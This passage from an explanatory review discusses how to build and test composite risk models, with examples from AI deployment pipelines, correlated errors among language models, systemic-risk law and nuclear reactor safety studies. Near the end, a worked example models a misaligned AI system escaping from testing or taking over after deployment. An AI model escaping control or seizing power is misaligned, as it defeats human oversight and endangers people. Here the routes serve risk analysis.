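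A threshold has to be compared with an estimate of total risk, but a set of scenarios covers only part of that risk, so its sum is closer to a lower bound than to a best guess. If nine scenarios add up to $1.2 billion and the threshold is $1 billion, a regulator has grounds to act, provided the estimates are sound. If they add up to $600 million, the regulator has learned very little, because the missing scenarios could easily account for the other $400 million. Murray and colleagues suggest scaling the threshold down, so that a scenario representing a tenth of its category gets a tenth of the category's threshold. The difficulty is that this requires knowing what share of the category each scenario represents.

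Whoever builds the model will have some influence on such choices. Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement in which developers do the modelling, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the results with limits they set in advance. They leave the choice of limits to policymakers because how much risk to accept is not a technical question.

### A sum that is not a causal account

All of these models are snapshots that somebody has to redo. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a model that would run alongside an AI system for as long as people use it. It predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings, measures how far the prediction was off, and infers what might explain the difference. It then adjusts the system's use of data, hardware or models to keep the risk within a budget. For this it divides the total risk R into three terms:

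R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

Banerjee and Raju start with the total and use the terms only to divide it up, somewhat as an accountant divides a building's rent between departments. They say this isn't a claim about causes, and they don't assume that the three sources are independent or that anyone could tell their effects apart by observing only the system's behaviour. The total includes interactions because the rating procedure assigns them to one term or another. This makes it different from the simple sum of isolated assessments that gave the hospital 2.7 cancelled operations a year instead of 11.7, although the two look alike.

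That is acceptable for keeping a budget, but it can mislead someone who is choosing a remedy. Suppose a dangerous set of documents does no harm with a weak model, and a strong model does no harm without the documents, but the documents and the strong model together create a risk of 10. The sum has to divide the 10 between them, perhaps as 5 for the data and 5 for the model. A reader would then expect deleting the documents to halve the risk, but it would remove all of it. Banerjee and Raju call the three-term version a deliberately restricted first approximation and allow for extra terms, including interactions. With an interaction term, the data and the model would each get 0 and their combination would get 10.

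## AI systems as parts of larger systems

Most of the risk models described so far focus on the AI system and the harm it could help to cause. But a company that adopts AI usually adds it to an existing process, alongside people, lorries and older software. The risk depends on what the AI replaces and what the rest of the process does when the AI fails. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, simulates a small process of this kind without AI, with AI in one stage, and with AI in every stage.

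### A delivery pipeline with and without AI

Perrier models a company that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them to customers. Each stage has one probability distribution for conventional methods and another for AI.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasting | Errors centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 15% | Standard deviation of 10%, plus a 2% chance of an "extreme" error |
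| Warehouse picking | 10 time units on average | 8 on average, plus a 2% chance of a breakdown that could cause a very long delay |
| Last-mile delivery | About 3 time units on average | About 2.4 on average, plus a small chance of an unusual delay |

In one version, a copula links the stages, so large forecast errors tend to coincide with slow picking, and slow picking is more weakly linked to slow delivery. The other version is a Markov chain in which each stage is working, has a minor failure or has a major failure, with probabilities that depend on the previous state. In the chain, AI makes minor failures rarer but adds a small chance of going straight to a major one. "Partial AI" means AI in the warehouse only. The two versions use different scales, so their losses are not comparable.

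| Version | AI use | Mean loss | Value-at-risk (95%) | Expected shortfall (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | None | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Copula | Partial | 10.9 | 37.8 | 44.8 |
| Copula | Full | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain | None | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Markov chain | Partial | 40.4 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| Markov chain | Full | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

With the copula, partial AI is better than no AI by every measure. Full AI has the lowest value-at-risk but the highest expected shortfall, so a manager who looks only at value-at-risk would choose the option with the largest average loss in the worst cases. With the Markov chain, every measure gets worse as the company adopts more AI.

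Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the average loss but makes extreme losses worse. But the average loss rises in the Markov version, and partial AI makes extreme losses smaller in the copula version.

### How much of the result was assumed

Perrier calls the pipeline a toy model, and no company supplied data for it. The AI stages can fail catastrophically because Perrier assumed they could, so the simulation is not evidence that real AI systems fail this way.

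Since few companies have long records of AI failures, Perrier proposes borrowing "lookalike" distributions from similar processes. An analyst could take the picking times of conventional warehouse robots and add a small chance of extreme failure, or could assume that the AI performs like the process it replaces and refit the distribution as data come in. Refitting should work reasonably well for ordinary days, but rare failures take much longer to show up. If the AI breaks down badly on one day in 1,000, there is a 69% chance that it won't do so in its first year, in which case the refitted distribution would make it look safer than it is.

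Some of the inputs also don't work as Perrier intended. The "extreme" forecast errors average 3.7, so they are usually smaller than the AI's ordinary errors, which average about 8 in either direction. The copula results seem to come from adding the three stages together, since 0 + 10 + 3.1 is close to the reported mean of 13.0. In that case, a forecast error of −15 cancels 15 units of delay, even though running out of stock is unlikely to make deliveries faster.

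The general method still works despite these problems. An analyst can replace the distribution for one stage, leave the others alone and recalculate the total. But the analyst also needs to know how often the AI stages fail together. If they all run on the same model, for example, a single flaw may make them all perform badly at once.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

The same problem can affect separate companies. Suppose ten retailers each need 100 crates from a supplier that can deliver 1,100. If one retailer's forecasting model orders 20% too much, total orders rise to 1,020, which the supplier can still fill. If all ten use that model and it makes the same mistake for each, orders rise to 1,200 and the supplier is 100 crates short.

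Buying models from different providers might solve this if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests how different their mistakes are. It uses answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford and the other by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For each pair of models, it looks only at questions that both got wrong, because two good models agree on most questions by being right.

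| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. But more accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. An analyst can't rely on provider names either, because one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

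*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that models share mistakes because providers train on overlapping public text, build new models from common bases and test them on the same benchmarks. The questions probably also explain some of the agreement. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models may choose them more often. An error in the answer key would have a similar effect, because every model that gave the right answer would be marked as making the same mistake.

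### What shared mistakes do to redundancy

Engineers have tried for decades to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, and John Knight showed that programs written by separate human teams often fail on the same inputs. Language models make extra versions easy to produce, so Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with twelve models, 224 programming problems and five programming languages in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*.

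Average reliability, the chance of passing every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with three voting and 0.91 with five. Five programs achieved 44% of the gain expected if their failures were independent, which implies that independent failures would have raised reliability to about 0.95. When all five came from the same model, they achieved only 24% of the gain expected from independent failures. These same-model groups were still more reliable than mixed ones (0.94 against 0.91), probably because more of them came from strong models. The programs' failures overlapped even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed value, where a backup would be most useful.

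Extra copies of an AI system soon stop helping much, as with generators under the beta-factor model. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) derives the limit for majority votes. Suppose each copy fails on 10% of questions, and that on half of all questions the copies either all succeed or all fail, while on the other half they fail independently. A majority vote then fails 6.4% of the time with three copies and 5.4% with five, and the rate can't fall below 5% however many copies are added.

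Voting among models can be less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84% of the questions right, while the best single model got 91%. For 98% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to shared mistakes, though weak models outvoting strong ones may also have contributed.

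*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) supports this second explanation. On a hard set of questions, votes among three models of unequal quality were on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group. When the models were about equally good, combining different models beat combining several answers from the best one by about 3 points on average. So diversity can help, but not enough to make up for weak models.

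Chen also measured how often all the models fail on the same problem. All 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or about 5%. Voting can't produce the right answer in these cases, and neither can a discussion that ends with the group adopting one of the original answers. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%, because, as with the chemical plant's three safeguards, information about pairs doesn't determine how often all fail together. The prediction also depends on using the right kind of correlation. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the wrong kind and found 32 times as many joint failures as predicted, instead of 2.5 times. The paper is a company preprint, and with only 17 cases the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

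The test format also affects how often all the models fail on the same question. At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen asked 79 of these questions without the answer options, every model failed on the same 10. Multiple choice hides some joint failures because, with dozens of models, at least one is likely to guess correctly. However, a panel of five language models graded the open answers, and the graders may have made the same mistakes as each other.

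When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. A company that uses one AI model to check another's work may therefore catch many random slips but miss the mistakes that both models make.

Redundancy can still reduce failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which voting among three programs written by AI agents cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

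### Systems that affect each other

In the tests above, each model answered on its own. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which many firms use language models to rank applicants. They had 20 models rate 60 real CVs against 30 real job descriptions. In one simulation, 20 firms with the same vacancy each interviewed the top quarter of applicants.

| How the firms rank applicants | Applicants with no interview |
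|---|---|
| Independently and at random | 0.3% |
| Each with a randomly chosen language model | About 20% |
| All with the same language model | 75% |

Some of the excluded 20% may be unsuited to the job. In a fuller simulation, each firm has one vacancy and makes another offer if an applicant turns it down. Applicants who find a job do better when all firms use the same model, because the top-ranked applicants receive several offers and can choose. The firms do worse, since they are less likely to hire the best candidates. Sending 30 applications instead of one makes an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job if firms rank people at random, but only about twice as likely if all firms use the same model.

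In other markets, AI systems also change the data the others use. If the ten retailers take the missing crates as a sign of rising demand, they may order even more next week. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, build a theoretical model of financial markets with this kind of feedback. In their model, forecasts change the prices they predict, similar algorithms trade in the same direction, and people become dependent on AI. Each of these effects strengthens the others.

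### When harm from AI counts as systemic

Hacker and colleagues reject the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and propose four criteria instead: how large and widespread the damage is, whether it harms society beyond the sum of the individual harms, whether it is hard to reverse, and whether complex connections let it spread unpredictably. They also distinguish four levels at which such risks arise.

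| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| One widely used model | The same bias affects hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Several models | Models trained on similar data make traders buy and sell together |
| A model within a platform | The chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent, at scale, on the social network X |
| A model within an institution | Predictive policing repeats past bias when it decides where to send officers |

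The single-model and multi-model levels correspond to the shared mistakes that Kim and colleagues measured. The other two levels depend on what surrounds the model. For example, a biased answer may reach one person in a private chat but millions through a platform's recommendations, so testing the model and the platform separately would miss part of the harm.

Hacker and colleagues test their criteria on discrimination, hallucinations (false statements by AI) and environmental damage. They compare the results with the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks.

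| Case | Digital Services Act | AI Act | Their criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Covered explicitly | Covered, in their view | Systemic |
| Hallucinations | Covered if they appear on a large platform and affect, for example, elections or personal rights | Doubtful, because more advanced models hallucinate less | Systemic if widespread |
| Environmental damage | Probably covered, though not named | Covered, in their view | Systemic |

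All three cases meet the criteria, so it is hard to tell how selective the criteria are. The paper also gives an example that would probably fail, in which ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. It treats this as a serious harm to him, but not a systemic one if such cases remain exceptional. None of the criteria has a numerical threshold, so two assessors could easily disagree about whether such cases are exceptional or widespread.

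Discrimination fits the cascading meaning of systemic risk fairly well. An applicant unfairly rejected by one firm can apply elsewhere, but this helps much less if the other firms' models share the same bias. The simulated job market shows how this could happen, though the simulation counted all excluded applicants without looking at protected groups. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is mixed on whether advanced models are more biased.

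The measured hallucination rates cited are 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now old models. The further steps, from false statements to a loss of trust in information and then to damaged democratic debate, are argued without measurements.

Environmental damage fits least well. The emissions of separate data centres mostly add up, so separate assessments could capture much of the risk. Hacker and colleagues do describe a feedback loop, in which a hotter climate increases the need for cooling and therefore for energy, but they don't estimate its size.

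### What researchers have measured

The evidence for these effects varies a great deal in strength.

| Effect | Kind of evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Different models give the same wrong answer | Measured | Mostly multiple-choice questions |
| Voting helps less than independence would imply | Measured | Short programming problems |
| The same applicants get no interviews anywhere | Simulated, using real CVs and models | Simplified job market |
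| AI makes a pipeline's worst losses larger | Simulated | Invented inputs |
| Trading algorithms reinforce each other's effects | Theoretical model | Depends on the model's assumptions |
| Hallucinations damage democratic debate | Argued | No estimate of size |

The measurements of shared mistakes could supply the joint failure rate that Perrier's pipeline lacks, but only if they come from the task the AI components will perform. Two models that get the same law questions wrong may fail on different days in a warehouse. A company would have to run its AI components on data from the same days, including days of unusual demand, and count how often they fail together.

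## Testing whether a composed model is right

A company that counts how often its components fail together has a figure that most models lack. Its estimate for the whole system can still be badly wrong, even if its figures for every component are good, and it will rarely have had enough disasters to discover the error.

### How correct parts give a wrong total

The simplest mistake is to leave out a scenario, and correct figures for every component would not make up for it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that risk assessments of American nuclear plants assumed that ageing does no damage, although ageing materials had killed four workers. The assessments also assumed that reactor pressure vessels could not fail, although one plant, Yankee Rowe, had to shut down because its vessel had become brittle.

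A link can also be wrong. In the hospital model, a long power cut stops the water pumps half the time. If the analyst had estimated this at one time in twenty, the hospital would have expected 3.6 cancelled operations a year instead of 11.7, even with correct figures for each service's own faults.

Two modules may also define the same word differently. Suppose the power company calls any cut of more than four hours "long" and expects one in 2% of years. The waterworks says its pumps stop in half of all long cuts, but it means cuts of more than a day, because its standby supply covers anything shorter. If one in five of the power company's long cuts lasts more than a day, power and water fail together in 0.2% of years, but multiplying the two reported figures gives 1%.

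Finally, small errors compound. Suppose five teams each estimate one factor in the yearly damage from a type of cyber attack: how many criminals attempt it, how often each one tries, what share of attempts get in, what share of those find anything worth stealing, and what each theft costs. Every team is right to within a factor of two, and their best guesses multiply to $10 million. The true damage could be as high as $320 million if every guess is half the true value, or as low as about $0.3 million if every guess is double it, a factor of 2⁵ = 32 either way.

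That is the worst case, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If each guess is equally likely to be half or double the true value, independently of the others, all five err in the same direction only one time in 16, and 62% of the time the total is within a factor of two of the truth. The worst case becomes much more likely if the errors have a common source, such as a security company's report that all five teams relied on.

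### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

Nuclear power is the best test case, because engineers estimated the risk decades ago and reactors have since run long enough to check the estimates. About 60 people, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, spent three years on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). They analysed two American reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), and put the uncertainty in such probabilities at a factor of five either way.

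When Rasmussen's team did their study, commercial reactors of the types they covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. At 95% confidence, that record alone rules out only core-melt rates above about one per 67 reactor-years, so any lower estimate had to come from the model. The team conceded that nobody could prove their list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

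The Commission later asked an independent group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed fault trees and event trees but could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. The original team had given no credit for operators' ability to improvise, as they did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and this made the risk look higher. Its poor treatment of shared causes of failure probably made the risk look lower. The reviewers were also unconvinced by the team's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added little to the risk.

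They were sure that the stated uncertainty was too small, but gave no figure of their own. One reason was that the study extended its results from two reactors to 100. The boiling-water reactor it studied had an automatic pump shutdown that made one route to a core melt ten times less likely, but many other reactors lacked this feature.

Lewis and colleagues were harshest about a calculation of the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion times. If one failure in 100 disabled all the rods (a beta factor of 1%), all three would fail once in a million times. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of these two bounds, one in a billion. The ordinary average is about one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues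 wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind", and would have preferred the team to report reasonable bounds instead of a single number.

Understating the uncertainty can also make the risk look smaller. The team mostly used log-normal distributions, which have a long tail of high values, and reported their medians. If a factor of five either way covers 90% of the probability, the mean is 1.6 times the median. If it takes a factor of 20 to cover 90%, the mean is more than five times the median.

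Lewis said in a television interview on *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report* that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty. Others disputed how large the error was. *WASH-1400* (1981), an early comparison of the predictions with operating experience, cites the Electric Power Research Institute's conclusion that the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly". Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, but also that the estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high.

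According to WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded to the review by saying it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. But it kept using the method, and in 1989 it published a draft of a successor study covering five plants.

### What the accident record can settle

The estimate can be checked against the several core melts since 1975, but the result depends on which accidents and reactors are counted. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts, or one per 1,900 reactor-years. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts three significant accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in over 20,000 reactor-years.

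| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Expected at one in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All core melts, including those at experimental reactors | 10 | About 19,000 | About 1 |
| Significant accidents at power plants | 3 | Over 20,000 | About 1 |
| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors counted separately | 5 | Over 20,000 | About 1 |
| Commercial plants in the United States | 1 | Roughly 4,500 (about 100 plants for 45 years) | About 0.2 |

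If the true rate were one in 20,000 and accidents were independent, the chance of ten or more accidents in the first row would be less than one in ten million. The chance would be about 8% for three or more in the second row and about 20% for at least one in the last row. The estimate therefore looks far too low or only slightly optimistic, depending on which row is used to test it.

Visualizing Energy itself argues that one in 1,900 overstates the current risk. Most of the ten accidents happened in the industry's early years, many of them at experimental reactors, and plants have changed a lot since then. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency makes a similar case by comparing core-damage frequencies across generations of reactor design. But the newest designs have a short operating record, so their frequencies have to come from models and can't be used to check whether those models are right.

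A fair test of the 1975 estimate would include only the kinds of reactor it covered. That excludes Chernobyl, which had a Soviet design, and the 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor, which was cooled by liquid sodium. It includes Fukushima, which had boiling-water reactors. The estimate was per reactor, so all three of Fukushima's melted cores should count. But one tsunami caused all three, so they are much weaker evidence about the rate than three unrelated accidents would be.

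On this reading, the true rate was probably a few times higher than the estimate, near the edge of the stated range or somewhat beyond it. The record is harder to reconcile with the claim that the estimate was 12 times too high, which would imply fewer than one core melt per 100,000 reactor-years.

Estimating risk from the accident record alone also leaves uncertainty. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* describes Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette's statistical analysis of 174 accidents. They estimated a 50% chance of an event at least as large as Three Mile Island within ten years, and of one at least as large as Fukushima within 50 years, but warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty". Engineers also change reactors after each serious accident, so part of the record describes plants as they were before those changes.

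### Modelling catastrophes that have never happened

Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the AI catastrophes being modelled have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Nobody can show that an untested model is accurate, and waiting for a catastrophe to test it would defeat its purpose. The 22 experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field, and they did not resolve this problem. Jackson and colleagues set a more modest aim of giving decision-makers enough information to act reasonably under uncertainty.

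Workshop participants also pointed out that a set of scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total risk, as with the nine cyber attacks. No objective standard exists for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, and coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, which has good catalogues of attacks. Lewis and colleagues accepted that no fault tree can be mathematically complete, but asked analysts to show with reasonable assurance that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. It is hard to see how anyone could currently show this for loss of control over AI.

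Adding detail to the scenarios doesn't solve the problem and can make an estimate look more accurate than it is. Suppose an expert thinks an attack has roughly an even chance of success, but finds anything from 35% to 66% plausible. A modeller splits the attack into ten steps and estimates a 93% chance of success for each, which gives an overall probability of 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 48%. The overall probability falls to 35% if each step is really 90% likely to succeed, and rises to 66% if each is 96% likely. The detailed estimate is as uncertain as the expert's, but the uncertainty is easier to miss because it comes from errors of only about three percentage points in each step.

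### Partial tests

Modellers can still test some properties of a model without a record of catastrophes. In a sensitivity analysis, they vary an input over its plausible range and see how much the result changes. In the hospital model, raising the chance that the waterworks fails through its own faults from 0.5% to 2% increases expected cancellations only from about 11.5 to 12.2. Raising the chance that a power cut stops the pumps from 25% to 100% increases them from 7.2 to 20.7. The link between the power supply and the pumps matters far more than the waterworks' own faults. But a sensitivity analysis can't reveal the importance of a link that isn't in the model.

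Another test is whether the factors keep the same order of importance when different people supply the inputs. In the earlier Shapley example, the number of attackers quadrupled and their success rate doubled, so the number of attackers accounted for two thirds of the increase in damage. If a second expert thinks AI will multiply the number of attackers by 1.5 and the success rate by three, the first factor's share falls to 27% and the order reverses. People using the model then have little guidance on which factor to tackle first. A stable order would be more useful, but it would not prove the model accurate, because the experts might share a misconception.

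Back-testing means running the model on past years and comparing its results with what happened. The workshop's participants pointed out that sources differ widely on the damage from past incidents. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether an attacker used AI, even when other sources confirm it. As criminals come to use AI routinely, attacks without it will become harder to find, and modellers will lose the baseline they need to measure AI's effect. They may then have to rely on experiments with volunteers.

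Such experiments can already test one module at a time. Suppose a model predicts that novices will complete one step of an attack 30% of the time with an AI system and 10% of the time without it. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to the two conditions and compare the results with the prediction. They should make this comparison before adding the new data to the model, because agreement with data the model already includes would be weak evidence that the model is right.

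Lewis and colleagues reported a similar check on reactors' emergency shutdown systems. The Commission's staff had found one case in 659 reactor-years, at a plant in Germany, where a test showed that the system would not have worked. If systems were tested monthly, such a fault would last about two weeks on average before somebody found it, so the chance that the system would be out of order when needed was about 0.0015 faults per reactor-year × 1/26 of a year, or six in 100,000. This was four to five times the 1975 estimate. A check like this can expose a weak module, but it doesn't test how the modules fit together.

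Models also need new checks as the world changes. Participants suggested recording the evidence behind each assumption, so that a model's maintainers can see which assumptions a new attack or a more capable AI system might overturn. They preferred this to updating models only on a fixed schedule, which wastes effort when little changes and may be too slow when a lot does.

### When several models agree

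Many participants expected the field to need several models instead of one. Climate scientists and epidemiologists already combine models, sometimes giving more weight to those that have predicted better. For AI catastrophes there are no outcomes to calculate such weights from, so modellers would have to choose them by judgement. The way models are combined can matter a lot. In the control rod example, two ways of averaging the same two models gave answers that differed by a factor of 500.

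Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase confidence, and that disagreement shows which assumptions matter. The difficulty is knowing how different the assumptions really are. Suppose three models all put a risk below a legal limit, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong about this. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong once in 1,000 times. If half of each model's errors come from an assumption that all three share, the chance is

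0.05 + 0.05³ ≈ 5%

This is the beta-factor formula with models in place of generators, so adding more models of the same kind would barely help. If the models agree, the choices on which they differ have little effect on the answer, but their agreement is no evidence for the assumptions they share.

Modellers of AI risk could easily share assumptions. They draw on the same few benchmarks, incident reports and experts, and the workshop discussed building models from standard, reusable components. Reusing components would save work and make models easier to compare, but a mistake in one would affect every model that used it, so it would help if some teams built their models from scratch. Carlucci and colleagues point out that STPA and similar methods are meant to make analysts' judgements open to inspection, not to eliminate them. If two teams draw different control structures for the same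 company, they can at least examine where their judgements differed.

### Rankings, thresholds and simpler models

A simpler model is better when the extra detail requires numbers that nobody can estimate, or when it would not change the decision. The number of possible dependencies grows quickly with the number of parts, so a model can reach this point with few parts. A simple model may also be easier to test. For example, a hospital may find records of how often other hospitals have lost power and water together, but none for each separate step leading to such a failure. Some workshop participants suggested combining several weak sources when data are poor, to get at least the order of magnitude. But a single overall estimate doesn't show which safeguard to improve, so choosing between safeguards requires a model of what each one does.

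Choosing between safeguards requires only a ranking, which can be correct even when the model's estimates have large errors. In the example with the five teams, halving the number of attempts leaves half the damage, and cutting the success rate by a third leaves two thirds. The first measure is better whether the total is $0.3 million or $320 million. But if the law sets a limit of $50 million, the model can't show whether the damage exceeds it.

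Lewis and colleagues drew the same distinction for reactors. They warned against uncritical use of the study's absolute figures, but wanted the Commission to base its priorities much more on the relative importance of different accidents. Rasmussen's team had found that a problem with a check valve contributed most to the risk of a core melt in one of their two reactors, and by 1978 it had been dealt with at the affected reactors. The team had also found that small coolant leaks, human errors and disturbances that force a shutdown were important, but the reviewers complained that the Commission's priorities did not adequately reflect this. All three combined in the accident at Three Mile Island six months after the review.

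Rankings are less reliable when the model has the wrong structure. In the earlier example, a misaligned AI system could cause a catastrophe after deployment or after escaping from testing. Suppose a government can either halve the chance of deployment or reduce the chance of a takeover from 25% to 15%.

| Routes in the model | Risk now | Halve deployment | Make takeover harder |
|---|---|---|---|
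| Deployment only | 5.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Deployment or escape | 8.8% | 7.5% | 5.3% |

The model without the escape route ranks the wrong measure higher, because a system that nobody deploys can still escape. Before relying on a ranking, analysts should therefore check whether it changes when they add a plausible missing route, as well as when they vary the numbers.

Comparing a risk with an absolute limit requires stronger evidence. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this use may call for cautious assumptions and upper bounds, whereas rough or lower-bound estimates may be enough to set priorities. An upper bound is hard to justify if the list of scenarios is incomplete. Frank von Hippel, one of the 1978 reviewers, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the probability of a core melt was far below the upper bound set by experience. For AI, the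 upper bound from experience is very loose. Even if the yearly risk had stayed constant, ten years without a catastrophe would rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above about 26%.
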